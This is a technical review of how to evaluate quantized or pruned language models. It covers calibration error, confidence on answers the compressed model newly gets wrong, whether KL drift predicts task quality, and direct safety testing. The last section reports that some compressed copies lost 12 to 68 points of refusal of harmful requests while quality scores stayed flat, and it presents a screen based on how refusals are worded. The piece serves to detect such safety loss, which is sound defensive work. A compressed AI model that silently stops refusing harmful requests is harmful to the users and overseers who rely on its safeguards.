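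$$\sqrt{\frac{2a(1-a)}{\pi n}}.$$

Even when a model is perfectly calibrated, the accuracy measured in a confidence bin differs from the bin's average confidence by chance. At 70% accuracy, this gap averages 1.2 percentage points in a bin of 1,000 answers and 3.7 points in a bin of 100. Expected calibration error (ECE) ignores the signs of these gaps, so they add up instead of cancelling. *Adaptive calibration error* avoids nearly empty bins by putting the same number of answers in each.

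There is no standard number of bins. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) used 15, while *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) used 10. An evaluator should use the same questions and bins for the reference and the variant, but some bias can remain because compression moves answers between bins. Resampling the questions and recomputing the difference in ECE each time gives a range for that difference. Repeating the evaluation with nothing changed also helps, because it shows how much ECE varies between runs. When Abbas and colleagues repeated their whole evaluation, ECE changed by an average of 0.0035.

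### Where the confidence comes from

On multiple-choice tests, evaluators score each option and convert the scores to probabilities with softmax. In *cloze scoring*, they append each option to the question separately and use the log-probability of its text. In *lettered scoring*, they list the options as A, B, C and so on, and use the probabilities of the letters.

The scoring method can reverse a result. Abbas and colleagues tested eight chat models with fewer than 2 billion weights on HaluEval, where a model must choose between a correct answer and an invented one. For SmolLM2-1.7B, 4-bit rounding raised accuracy by 9.8 points with cloze scores averaged over tokens and by 0.8 points with summed scores, but lowered it by 13.6 points when the model answered by letter. One reason is that 4-bit rounding changed how often each of the eight models picked the first option. Evaluators should therefore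 score answers the way the deployed software will.

One way to measure confidence in a generated answer is to multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but this penalizes long answers. The usual correction is to take the $n$th root of the product, where $n$ is the number of tokens. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36 and its cube root is 0.71.

Both scores measure how predictable the wording is, which can differ from how likely the answer is to be true. For example, a model may put most of its probability on one date but split that probability between "4 May" and "May 4". One remedy is *isotonic regression*, which uses questions with known answers to fit a curve from score to accuracy that never falls as the score rises.

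### Why two ECE values are not enough

Suppose a reference and a variant each answer the same 1,000 two-option questions, always at 70% confidence:

| | Variant right | Variant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reference right | 640 | 60 |
| Reference wrong | 60 | 240 |

Both models get 700 right, so both have an ECE of zero. Their Brier scores (0.21) and NLLs (0.61) are also identical, although 12% of the answers changed. Each of these measures uses only one model's confidences and results, so it can't show whether the two models were right on the same questions.

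Comparing the models question by question shows the change. The *knowledge-loss rate* is the share of the reference's right answers that the variant gets wrong, here 60 of 700, or 8.6%. *Confidence on lost knowledge* is the variant's confidence in those newly wrong answers. Here it is 70%, the same as for its right answers, so no confidence threshold could separate them from the right answers.

Wu and Xu define the change in confidence on each question as the absolute difference between the two models' highest probabilities. In the example, this is zero for every question because both models are always 70% confident, even when they choose different answers. Tracking the probability of the reference's answer detects these differences. On the 120 changed questions, it falls from 70% to 30%, an average fall of 4.8 points over the whole test. Since rises and falls can cancel, both the average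 change and the average absolute change are generally worth reporting.

### How much compression changes calibration

In an early study, *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?*, Proskurina, Brun and colleagues (2024) used GPTQ to make 4-bit copies of models from four families and tested them on six commonsense benchmarks. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, the average probability of the correct option fell by 0.6 to 3.1 points in four models with about 7 billion weights. The models' confidence in wrong answers stayed at about 95%, so they were badly overconfident both before and after quantization. Confidence changed most on questions where the original model had been unsure.

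Later results are mixed. Abbas and colleagues tested 8-bit and 4-bit copies of their eight models on five benchmarks, which gave 80 changes in ECE. The 95% interval excluded zero for 11 of these, compared with about 4 expected by chance. ECE improved in six of the 11 and worsened in five. They also tested whether the changes were small enough to ignore, and could show that 68 of the 80 were within 0.03 of zero.

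The largest increase in expected calibration error (ECE), 0.154, was for a 4-bit copy of SmolLM2-135M on yes-or-no questions. But the original model could barely tell right answers from wrong ones on this task. Quantization mainly reduced its share of "yes" answers from 58% to 19%, although "yes" was correct for 62% of the questions. After a constant adjustment to correct this bias, ECE was 0.031 lower than before quantization. Evaluators should therefore check for a shift towards one answer before concluding that a model has become overconfident.

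*Bits or permutations?* (2026) found larger increases using lettered scoring. At 4 bits, ECE rose from 0.182 to 0.332 for a model with 0.6 billion weights and from 0.240 to 0.284 for one with 1.7 billion. Averaging each option's probability over four orderings of the options reduced the 4-bit figures to 0.087 and 0.086. Averaging lowered the confidence when the answer depended on the order, so much of the measured overconfidence came from presenting the options in only one order.

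### Confidence on lost knowledge

In *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) provide the most detailed evidence on newly wrong answers. They applied 11 quantization and pruning methods to Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The main comparison covers 35 settings per model, or 105 compressed copies. The models answered factual questions from memory. The questions came from PopQA (about 14,000) and Head-to-Tail (18,171), which both group questions by how well known their subjects are.

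Wu and colleagues measured confidence with the $n$th-root score, then converted it to an expected accuracy by isotonic regression, fitted separately for each copy on 20% of the questions. The table shows three mild settings for Llama. The last column gives the median confidence in lost PopQA answers about obscure, moderately known and well-known subjects.

| Compression | Lost on PopQA | Lost on Head-to-Tail | Median confidence when lost |
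|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit GPTQ | 22.3% | 26.3% | 0.50 / 0.56 / 0.60 |
| 30% of weights pruned (Wanda) | 22.6% | 26.5% | 0.51 / 0.53 / 0.59 |
| 5% of layers removed (ShortGPT) | 35.0% | 46.7% | 0.46 / 0.49 / 0.51 |

These rates are shares of the questions that the original model answered correctly. The paper's formula divides by all questions, but the reported results can't follow that formula, because some rates exceed 97% and the original Llama answered only 26% of PopQA correctly. The rates also leave out questions that only the compressed model answered correctly, so a 22% loss doesn't mean that accuracy fell by 22%. Without a null variant, it isn't clear how many of the losses are ordinary numerical noise.

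After isotonic regression, about half the answers with a confidence of 0.5 to 0.6 should be right, whereas the original Llama was right on only about a quarter of all PopQA questions. The lost answers therefore looked more reliable than a typical answer, and a user would have had little warning that they were wrong.

The pattern across subjects was less consistent. On PopQA, 93 of the 105 copies lost a larger share of answers about well-known subjects than about obscure ones, but on Head-to-Tail only 48 did. Confidence in lost answers was higher for well-known subjects in 55 copies on PopQA and 78 on Head-to-Tail.

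Confidence also did not fall reliably as the damage grew. When Wu and colleagues reduced Llama from 4 to 3 to 2 bits with GPTQ, the PopQA loss rate rose from 22.3% to 53.0% to 97.3%, and median confidence in lost answers about obscure subjects fell from 0.50 to 0.38 to 0.03. But with another 2-bit method, OmniQuant, confidence stayed around 0.4 even though accuracy was below 2%. When they removed 15% of Qwen3-8B's layers instead of 10%, the loss rate rose from 58.3% to 61.2% and median confidence rose from 0.62 to 0.72.

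Judged by ECE, though, most copies looked better calibrated than the original. Their ECE was lower for 100 of the 105 copies on PopQA and 95 on Head-to-Tail, and some of the largest drops were in models that had stopped working. The gap in any bin can't exceed the larger of its accuracy and its confidence, so ECE can't exceed overall accuracy plus average confidence. The 2-bit GPTQ copy of Llama was right on 1.05% of PopQA questions, so its ECE had to be small if its average confidence was also only a few per cent.

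Refitting the confidence curve for each copy probably lowered expected calibration error (ECE) as well. After refitting, ECE mainly measures how well a curve fitted on 20% of the questions works on the rest. A deployed copy that still uses the original network's curve could be much worse calibrated. ECE is therefore only informative alongside accuracy, the knowledge-loss rate and confidence on lost knowledge.

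### Choosing tuning text to preserve confidence

Yang and colleagues tested whether better tuning text can preserve a model's confidence. They made 4-bit copies of eight models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion weights and evaluated them on nine benchmarks. The table shows how often each measure got worse across the 72 combinations of model and benchmark. NF4 is a 4-bit format that needs no tuning text.

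| 4-bit copy | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NF4 | 84.7% | 66.7% | 84.7% | 81.9% |
| GPTQ, tuned on Wikipedia | 76.4% | 58.3% | 63.9% | 83.3% |
| GPTQ, tuned on random questions | 83.3% | 61.1% | 76.4% | 86.1% |

ECE worsened least often for all three, so an evaluator who checked only ECE would have missed many declines. These counts don't measure the size of the changes. On six of the benchmarks, the original models' average confidence was 84.2% when they were right and 70.7% when they were wrong, a gap of 13.5 points. The gap shrank to 12.5 points both with NF4 and with GPTQ tuned on random questions, so confidence became slightly less useful for spotting errors.

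Doubt-Preserving Quantization tunes GPTQ on questions the original network was unsure about. It scores doubt as one minus the difference between the two highest option probabilities, so a 51–49 split scores 0.98 and a 95–5 split scores 0.10. One recipe combines 96 high-doubt questions with 32 generic examples.

In the main test, the models judged whether a passage contains the answer to a question, which determines whether a system should answer at all. Copies tuned on Wikipedia agreed with the originals on 74.5% of questions, copies tuned on random questions on 82.7%, and copies tuned with the doubt recipe on 85.0%. Most of the improvement came from using questions instead of encyclopaedia text. The doubt recipe also used training questions from the same benchmark, which may have helped.

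One model, Llama-3.2-1B, lowered these averages sharply. Across the other seven models, the doubt recipe averaged 93.6% agreement and a close variant averaged 93.3%. The original averages imply that Wikipedia tuning reached at most about 85.1% on those seven. The advantage over Wikipedia text therefore remains, but the exact recipe seems to matter little.

None of the tuning texts was best for everything. On the six benchmarks where every question has an answer, the doubt recipe's agreement was 81.8%, while NF4, which used no tuning text, reached 86.4%.

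A copy can also stay closer to the original and be less well calibrated. With AWQ, another quantizer that uses tuning text, copies tuned on a mix containing half high-doubt questions agreed with the originals on the passage test slightly more often than copies tuned on Wikipedia (85.6% against 84.8%). But their ECE was higher, at 0.250 against 0.212. If the original's confidence was already unreliable, preserving it may not be what the user needs.

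### What a temperature correction can repair

Dividing all the logits by a temperature makes the probabilities sharper or flatter. Suppose the original assigns probabilities of 90% and 10% to two options, and compression flattens these to 80% and 20%. A temperature of about 0.63 restores the original probabilities. Guo and colleagues found that a single temperature, fitted on examples with known answers, calibrated most of their networks as well as more complex methods did.

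Changing the temperature can't change the order of the options, because dividing their scores by the same positive number leaves the larger one larger. If the original gives "yes" 70% and "no" 30%, and the compressed copy reverses them, no temperature can raise the copy's "yes" above 50%.

Yang and colleagues fitted the best temperature for each model and benchmark. This moved the expected calibration error (ECE) of the Wikipedia-tuned copies from 0.015 above the originals' to 0.048 below it on the six benchmarks, without changing accuracy or agreement with the originals. The originals had no such correction, so the result partly reflects their own poor calibration. Methods that adjust each option separately can change answers, but not necessarily back to the original's. One of them raised accuracy from 68.3% to 70.3% but reduced agreement with the original from 82.5% to 77.7%.

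TempQuant, by Athmaram and colleagues, picks the temperature and top-p cutoff that bring a compressed model's token probabilities closest to the original's. It doesn't use correct answers, so it doesn't calibrate confidence. If it worked perfectly, the compressed model would be as overconfident as the original.

Its results also show why using a single temperature is a compromise. A lower temperature helps when the top token is unchanged, because the compressed model has usually only spread its probability out, but a higher one helps when the top token has flipped, because it gives some probability back to the original's choice. Flips account for most of the KL divergence, so TempQuant raised the temperature for the 3-bit copy of Qwen3-4B from 0.6 to 1.01, even though the copy's probabilities were already too spread out.

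This raised the copy's accuracy on a set of maths problems from 23.7% to 51.0%, mostly because fewer responses got stuck in loops. The original scored about 96%. Even choosing the ideal temperature and cutoff for every token, which requires running the original, removed only 84% of the KL divergence. The gains were large only for copies that tended to loop.

*Quantizing Diffusion LLMs under Parallel Decoding* (2026) found a similar limit in diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once. Quantization shrank the gap between the top two tokens to about 74% of its original size but hardly changed the overall spread of logits. The shrinkage varied with the original model's confidence, so no single temperature could undo it at every confidence level.

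### When low-confidence answers go to a person

For a system that sends low-confidence answers to a person, what matters is which answers are on each side of the threshold. Suppose a system handles 1,000 questions with a threshold of 80%:

| | Variant answers | Variant defers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference answers | 540 | 60 |
| Reference defers | 60 | 340 |

The reviewers get 400 questions with either model. But suppose 30 of the reference's 600 answers were wrong, including 3 of the 60 that the variant defers, and 20 of the variant's 60 new answers are wrong. If the other 540 answers are unchanged, users see 47 errors instead of 30, which raises the error rate from 5.0% to 7.8%.

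An evaluator should therefore report the share of questions deferred, the error rate among the answers that users see, and how many newly wrong answers pass the threshold. The Llama results suggest that the last number can be large. For the 4-bit GPTQ copy, the median confidence in newly wrong PopQA answers was at least 0.50 for every group of subjects, so a threshold of 0.5 would let through about half or more of these answers.

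The confidence threshold below which answers go to reviewers needs to be reset for the compressed copy, using questions with known answers. If compression lowers confidence on all questions, keeping the old threshold sends more correct answers to reviewers. When each question has two possible answers, moving the threshold has the same effect as changing the temperature, because both keep the questions in the same order of confidence.

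Neither can help if wrong answers now have as much confidence as right ones. The *AUROC* measures this as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly and 0.5 when it does no better than chance.

Before turning to human review, which takes more work, a team can send uncertain cases to a more precise copy of the model. Wu and Xu propose this for prompts with a small margin. It can correct an answer that compression changed if the compressed model's confidence is low, but it won't catch a changed answer given with high confidence.

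## What drift does and does not predict about task quality

A variant can differ from the reference in its logits, decisions and confidence and still do its job equally well. Some people judge a variant by its distance from the reference, because they think it should imitate the reference. Others judge it only by task results, because a changed answer may be a better one.

### Imitation or results

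The best argument for imitation is that benchmarks cover only a small part of what a model does. Good scores on seven benchmarks are weak evidence about an eighth task, but a copy whose probabilities nearly match the original's on varied text will probably behave like it elsewhere. Benchmark scores can also miss changes in the tasks they cover. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* calls a copy *task-lossless* if it keeps about 99% of the original's average benchmark score, and *distribution-lossless* if its mean TV from the original is at most about 0.01. On school maths problems, a task-lossless copy of Qwen3-8B was as accurate as the original but wrote 2.2% more reasoning tokens, so it cost slightly more to run. A distribution-lossless copy wrote no more than the original.

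The best argument for judging a compressed model by its task results is that the original makes mistakes. If the original gets 60% of questions right, a perfect imitation repeats its mistakes on the other 40%. Many differences from the original are also harmless, just as two programs can have almost no lines in common and pass the same tests. Even an uncompressed model's benchmark scores vary by about 1% between runs when it samples its answers. Close imitation also takes more memory. Llama-3.3-70B needed 3.59 bits per weight (about 31 GB) to be task-lossless but 6.55 (about 57 GB) to be distribution-lossless.

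In 2024 the software company Red Hat ran over half a million evaluations of its own 8-bit and 4-bit copies of Llama 3.1. The copies kept over 99% of the originals' average score on one set of academic benchmarks. Red Hat had tuned the quantization on that set, so a second, harder set was a fairer test. On the second set, the copies kept close to 99% on average and at least 96% in every case. The smallest model's copies often chose different words from the original but largely kept its meaning. The benchmark scores are averages, so they don't show how many individual answers changed.

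The disagreement would matter less if distance reliably predicted results, because one cheap measurement would then satisfy both sides.

### Close to the reference, KL stops ranking variants

In *Displacement Is Not Direction*, Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026) tested this on 28 published variants of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a general-purpose model, and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, which specialises in code. They measured each variant's mean KL from the BF16 reference on Wikipedia text and averaged its scores on benchmarks of coding, maths, tool use and following instructions. The table gives the rank correlation between KL and average score. It would be −1 if a higher KL always meant a lower score, and 0 if the two orderings were unrelated.

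| Variants compared | Qwen3.6 | Devstral |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.72 (28 variants) | −0.86 (41) |
| Close to the reference | 0.00 (17) | −0.24 (16) |
| Further away | −0.80 (11) | −0.94 (25) |

Among the variants a user would seriously consider, KL had no detectable relationship with the score. KL correlates well with the score over the full range of variants, but most of that correlation comes from heavily compressed variants that are clearly worse.

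The choice of KL statistic doesn't explain this. Nikolić and colleagues repeated the analysis with 14 measures, including the median and 99th percentile of KL, changes in perplexity, agreement on the top token, longer contexts, and KL on the model's responses alone. Among the variants close to the reference, no correlation was stronger than 0.25 in either direction.

The study's definition of "close" is a bigger concern. It used KL cutoffs (0.064 for Qwen3.6 and 0.027 for Devstral) below which the correlation was not statistically significant, which makes the finding partly circular. The study therefore also tried a definition without KL, keeping every variant with at least 99% of the reference's score. The correlations were still only −0.07 and −0.23, but they strengthened to −0.55 and −0.47 when variants that had lost up to 2.5% were included.

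The samples are also small. For the 17 Qwen3.6 variants, the 95% interval runs from −0.53 to +0.54, so a moderate relationship in either direction is possible. There may also have been little real difference in quality to detect. Two 6-bit Devstral files from different publishers had the same size and the same KL, 0.0027, but scored 0.711 and 0.697, a gap equal to two thirds of the range of scores among the 16 close variants.

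The researchers also have a commercial interest in the result, because they work at ByteShape, which published ten of the 28 Qwen3.6 variants. One of those ten had the highest score, 0.731, although its KL was about six times the lowest in the group. However, the models and most of the benchmarks are public, so others can check the finding.

### Volume and direction

Nikolić and colleagues explain the result by splitting a change in score into two parts. Suppose a benchmark has $N$ prompts, each of which a model passes or fails. The variant passes $g$ prompts that the reference fails and fails $d$ prompts that the reference passes, so its number of passes changes by $g - d$.

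Call the total number of changed outcomes the *volume*, $v = g + d$, and the share of them that are improvements $f = g/v$. Then $g = fv$ and $d = (1-f)v$, so $g - d = (2f - 1)v$. Dividing by $N$ gives

$$\text{score}_{\text{variant}} = \text{score}_{\text{reference}} + \frac{v\,(2f-1)}{N}.$$

If half the changes are improvements, $2f - 1$ is zero and the score stays the same no matter how many outcomes change. The formula is exact whenever the score is the share of prompts passed.

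Suppose a reference passes 600 of 1,000 prompts, and two variants have the same KL and each change 80 outcomes:

| | Newly passed | Newly failed | Share improved | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant A | 48 | 32 | 0.60 | 0.600 + 0.080 × 0.20 = 0.616 |
| Variant B | 28 | 52 | 0.35 | 0.600 − 0.080 × 0.30 = 0.576 |

The variants have drifted equally far, but their scores differ by four percentage points.

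KL divergence mainly tracks how many task outcomes change. Among the variants close to the reference, its rank correlation with the number of changed outcomes was 0.94 for Qwen3.6 and 0.55 for Devstral. Its correlation with the share of those changes that were improvements was −0.14 for Qwen3.6 and −0.41 for Devstral, neither statistically significant. Across all variants, the correlation with the share of improvements was much stronger, at −0.70 for Qwen3.6 and −0.86 for Devstral.

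A likely reason is that small shifts mostly change answers the original model chose by a narrow margin. Dutta and colleagues found that wrong answers change more often than right ones, so newly corrected answers can offset much of the loss from right answers that become wrong. Larger shifts also change confident answers, which are more often right, so most of the additional changes reduce accuracy.

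### Why accuracy can still hold below a KL of 0.01

*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, also from 2026, seems at first to contradict this. It reports adding increasing random noise to the weights of six models and testing them on reasoning, knowledge, maths, code and finding facts in long texts. All six kept their original accuracy while KL stayed below 0.01. Above that, accuracy at first fell roughly in a straight line, and maths and code were more sensitive than finding facts.

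The two findings are compatible because one is about the level of the scores and the other is about their order. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B with a KL of 0.0172 kept 97.9% of the original's average score. If the loss were proportional to KL, a copy with a KL of 0.01 would lose about 1.2% and one with a KL of 0.001 about 0.1%, so choosing the second would gain about 1% on average. The scores of the two Devstral files with identical KL differed by 2%, which is enough to hide such a gain.

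Nikolić and colleagues' own data fit this explanation. The 12 Devstral variants with a KL below 0.01 scored between 0.690 and 0.711. Four others, with a KL between 0.020 and 0.027, scored between 0.694 and 0.697. All 16 scored well, but KL didn't predict which would score best.

A KL of 0.01 is not a universal limit, however. A 4-bit copy of Llama-3.3-70B had a KL of 0.0244, higher than the Llama-3.1-8B copy's, but kept 99.9% of its original's score. The noise experiment also computed KL over only the ten most likely tokens, and some compression methods may not behave like random noise. A developer can instead measure KL and benchmark scores for one moderately compressed copy and use the resulting line to estimate the KL at which that model would lose 1%. The estimate is unreliable if that copy is badly damaged, and the method's developers advise against using a 3-bit copy.

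### Drift inside the network

Evaluators can also compare the two networks' internal vectors. *PRISM* (Lin and Sun, 2026) uses the vectors that enter the output layer to bound how much a variant's *loss* (the logarithm of its perplexity) can change.

Their starting point is an exact formula for the mean squared distance between the two models' vectors:

$$(\rho_{\text{ref}} - \rho_{\text{var}})^2 + 2\,\rho_{\text{ref}}\,\rho_{\text{var}}\,(1 - \Omega)$$

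Here $\rho$ is the typical length of a model's vectors, and $\Omega$ measures how well the two sets match apart from their overall scale, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The first term captures a change of scale and the second a change of shape. Lin and Sun take the square root of the sum and multiply it by the most that moving a vector by one unit could change the loss. If the compression also changed the output layer, they add a term for that change.

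For a 2-bit copy of Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions, the typical length rose from 139.0 to 143.9 and $\Omega$ was 0.775. This makes the scale term about 24 and the shape term about 9,000, so almost all of the internal drift was a change of shape.

Across two models and five benchmarks, the rank correlation between this limit and the actual size of the change in loss averaged 0.875. As an estimate of the change itself, though, the limit is useless, as some of the results for Llama-3.1-8B on the exam questions show:

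| Version | Limit on the change in loss | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 6.1 | 0.0017 |
| 8-bit (Q8_0) | 23.0 | 0.0002 |
| 6-bit (Q6_K) | 56.7 | 0.0049 |
| 4-bit (Q4_K_M) | 98.1 | 0.036 |
| 4-bit (GPTQ) | 136.7 | 0.142 |
| 4-bit (NF4) | 155.4 | 0.075 |
| 2-bit (Q2_K) | 267.7 | 0.366 |

The limit is over 700 times too high for the 2-bit copy and about 100,000 times too high for the 8-bit one. One reason is that the proof assumes the worst possible sensitivity at every token, although the loss barely responds when the model is confident and correct. Another is that increases and decreases in loss partly cancel in the average, while the limit ignores their signs. The limit can still rank variants, because within one model and benchmark a larger internal shift usually goes with a larger change in loss.

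The ranking is still imperfect. The 8-bit copy has a higher limit than the FP16 copy but a smaller change in loss, and NF4 has a higher limit than GPTQ but about half the change in loss. The correlation of 0.875 also covers copies from 16 to 2 bits. As with KL, a strong correlation over that range doesn't show that the measure can rank the most mildly compressed copies.

Two older measures of internal similarity, CKA and SVCCA, ranked the variants about as well, at 0.899 each. Lin and Sun don't present their method as a replacement for evaluation, and the run that produces the vectors also gives the actual change in loss with no extra computation. The limit can also show which part of a network changed. In a 6-bit copy of Qwen3-8B, quantizing the output layer accounted for three quarters of the total. The limit also works with very little text. Computed on eight text sequences per benchmark,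 a version of it had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the changes in loss measured on 512. The change in loss measured on those eight alone had a correlation of 0.80.

Internal measures can also raise false alarms. In *The Geometric Canary*, Raju (2026) altered models with small add-on weight matrices and tested how often two measures signalled drift when accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. Procrustes distance, which measures what still differs after rotating one set of vectors to fit the other, did so in 38.7% of cases. Raju's own measure, which compares the pattern of distances between inputs, did so in 6.5%. These rates may not hold for quantization, which the false-alarm test didn't include.

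### When more drift means less damage

More drift can even go with less damage. Kim and Kratsios (2026), in *Scalar Smoothness Is One Point on a Besov Spectrum*, quantized one block of a network at a time to 4 bits and measured how far the output probabilities moved and how much the loss rose on separate text. In the language model Pythia-6.9B, the rank correlation between the two was −0.45, so blocks that moved the output more tended to raise the loss less. Four new samples of text gave the same result. In models with up to 1.4 billion weights, however, more drift went with more damage.

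The explanation is that KL weights each token by the reference's probability, while loss depends on which token is correct. If $t_i$ is the true probability that token $i$ comes next, the loss rises by $\sum_i t_i \ln(p_i/q_i)$. The formula for KL is the same with $p_i$ in place of $t_i$, so

$$\text{increase in loss} - \text{KL} = \sum_i (t_i - p_i)\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

In the three-token example, compression made "yes" less likely and "no" more likely, giving a KL of 0.029. With that same KL, the loss rises by 0.24 if "yes" is correct and falls by 0.26 if "no" is correct.

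Imitating the reference would be the right goal if its probabilities were exactly correct. In the formula, $t_i$ would then equal $p_i$ everywhere, and any drift would increase the loss by exactly the KL. A less accurate reference leaves more room for a change to improve on it.

Kim and Kratsios found that the increase in loss on a small sample of text predicted the damage on other text far better, with a rank correlation of 0.99. They then registered predictions for Pythia-12B before testing it. In that test, drift had a correlation of −0.22 with damage, while the loss-based score had a correlation of 0.97. Among the registered rules, keeping the blocks with the highest loss-based scores at 8 bits gave the lowest perplexity. These results suggest that developers who use KL to decide which layers to protect should also check the loss. Doing so needs no additional runs, because ordinary text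 already contains the correct next token.

### Can drift reveal a wrong answer?

In a test on programming problems by Nikolić and colleagues, the drift on each response, measured as KL, was a poor guide to whether the answer was wrong. For five Qwen3.6 variants, typical KL was only 8% to 22% higher on failed problems than on solved ones. They also compared one variant with each of five others on the problems that only one of the two solved. The variant with the lower KL on a problem was the one that solved it 42% to 49% of the time, no better than chance.

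A user who has two copies of a model could instead check whether they agree. Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested this with the small models Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on 8,398 multiple-choice questions. An 8-bit copy answered each question, and a copy with fewer bits read the same prompt. The less probability the second copy gave an answer, the more doubtful they considered it. The table shows the AUROC, here the chance that a wrong answer looks more doubtful than a right one, on the half of the questions they held out for testing.

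| Signal | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy of the 8-bit copy's answer | 0.682 | 0.767 |
| Disagreement with a 6-bit copy | 0.684 | 0.766 |
| Disagreement after shifting the order of the options | 0.732 | 0.809 |

Disagreement between the two copies was no better at finding errors than the entropy of the first copy's probabilities, which doesn't require running a second copy. The two signals were largely redundant, with a rank correlation of 0.83 on the smaller model. Adding random noise to the weights worked about as well as rounding them, so the disagreement doesn't seem to measure anything specific to quantization.

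With a 3-bit copy, higher divergence could go with right answers instead of wrong ones. The JS divergence between the two copies of the smaller model had an AUROC of 0.41, because the 3-bit copy is nearly random and disagrees most with confident answers, which are more often right. Asking the 8-bit copy again with the options in a different order worked better, although it needed about a third more memory traffic than running the 6-bit copy. The study covers only small models and simple rounding, so larger models may behave differently.

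### What a low or high figure supports

A low drift figure is good evidence that a variant's overall score is close to the reference's, at least on tasks similar to the test text. A count of changed outcomes gives a firmer limit, because if 2% of outcomes changed, accuracy can't have moved by more than two percentage points. KL gives no such guarantee, especially for long generated answers. Low drift also doesn't mean that the answers are good, since a close copy of a weak model is also weak.

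Slightly higher drift is not evidence of lower task quality. When several compressed variants are all close to the original, an evaluator should choose between them on task results, speed and memory. If the task results are also too close to tell apart, the choice probably matters little for those tasks.

A very high KL is a strong warning of poor task performance. In Nikolić and colleagues' data, every variant with a KL above 0.19 scored below every variant in the close group, for both models. Between the two extremes, drift doesn't reliably predict task quality. One Qwen3.6 variant with a KL of 0.069 scored 0.721, on par with many variants that drifted far less, while another with a KL of 0.099 scored 0.695. In that range, an evaluator has to run the tasks and count the gains and losses separately. Even then, good task results don't show that a variant is still safe.

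## Testing refusal, bias and other safety behaviour directly

Most drift tests use ordinary text, such as Wikipedia articles or worked maths solutions, which contains almost nothing a model should refuse. Safety behaviour therefore needs separate tests, run on both the original and the compressed model.

### Why average drift can miss a change in refusal

Adding harmful requests to a drift test isn't enough, because whether a chat model refuses depends largely on the first few tokens of its reply. The rest of the reply usually follows from them.

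An evaluator who sees only the average KL divergence can miss that a compressed model has stopped refusing. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 replies of 200 tokens each, and ten of them are refusals. In all ten, compression cuts the probability of opening with a refusal from 90% to 10%. If refusing and complying are the only two outcomes, the KL divergence at each of those positions is about 1.8, which is very large. But together they add only 0.00009 to the mean over all 200,000 tokens. The 8-bit copy of Llama 3 8B in the llama.cpp results had a mean KL divergence about 16 times that.

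### Refusal can fall while quality holds

Developers often check a compressed model's quality first and test its safety only if the quality looks wrong. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested that shortcut on 51 combinations of model and format, covering six models with up to about 7 billion weights each. The quality measures included BERTScore, which compares the meaning of a model's text with that of a reference answer. The safety tests covered refusal of harmful requests, jailbreaks, truthfulness and stereotyped answers.

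In nine of the 51 combinations, quality rose or fell by less than two points while the refusal rate fell by 12 to 68 percentage points. A tenth combination narrowly missed the quality limit. The table shows seven of the nine.

| Model | Format | Change in BERTScore | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4-bit GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4-bit AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
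| Phi-2 | 4-bit GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4-bit AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 3-bit llama.cpp | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | 4-bit GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2-bit llama.cpp | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine came from the 11 copies made with AWQ or GPTQ. None of the six 4-bit llama.cpp copies was among the nine, although one failed another of Kadadekar's checks.

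The size of the fall depends on how one counts refusals. Kadadekar used two methods: matching typical phrases, and an AI judge, which is a separate language model that reads and labels each reply. On one Mistral copy the two methods differed by 65 points. The largest changes measured with the judge were 57 points for AWQ and 51 for GPTQ, smaller than the largest falls in the table. The general result seems sound, because each of the ten suspect copies stayed in its category after a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 items.

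Llama 3.2 1B probably scored eight points higher after compression to 4 bits because its text changed in style or length, not because the model improved. A distance measure such as KL might have detected that change. Kadadekar's results are therefore stronger evidence against quality scores than against drift measures.

Kadadekar also correlated quality with safety across the formats of each model. For all 36 pairings of a quality measure with a safety measure, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. One would expect this if quality and safety were unrelated, since random signs would be mixed across six models 97% of the time. A developer therefore can't infer a change in safety from a change in quality.

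### Screening by how refusals are worded

A model that refuses reliably tends to open most of its refusals in the same way. In the copies that lost refusals, Kadadekar found that the openings became more varied and the remaining refusals longer. The *Refusal Template Stability Index* turns this into a score with four features: the share of refusals that use the commonest opening, the number of different openings relative to the number of refusals, how evenly the refusals are spread over those openings, and their average length. The score is

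$$\text{RTSI} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} w_i\,\phi_i,$$

where $\phi_i$ is the size of the change in feature $i$ from the original model, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 across the study. The weight $w_i$ is larger for features that correlated more strongly with lost refusals.

In the GPTQ copy of Llama 3.2 1B, the share of the most common opening fell by 33.5 percentage points and the average refusal grew by 68 tokens, which gave a score of 0.43. With a cutoff of 0.10, the screen flagged 22 of the 45 compressed copies, including all ten suspect ones.

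This success partly reflects the fact that Kadadekar tested the screen on the same 45 copies used to fit the weights and choose the cutoff. Kadadekar got the same result after leaving out one copy at a time and refitting the weights, but kept the features and the cutoff fixed. Ten detections out of ten are also compatible with a true detection rate as low as 72%. The study covers only models up to the 7-billion-parameter class, single English prompts and labels from AI judges, and Kadadekar advises recalibrating the screen before using it elsewhere.

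The screen also saves little work, because it needs both models' replies to harmful prompts, and an evaluator who has those replies can have them judged directly.

### Measuring the shift on the same prompts

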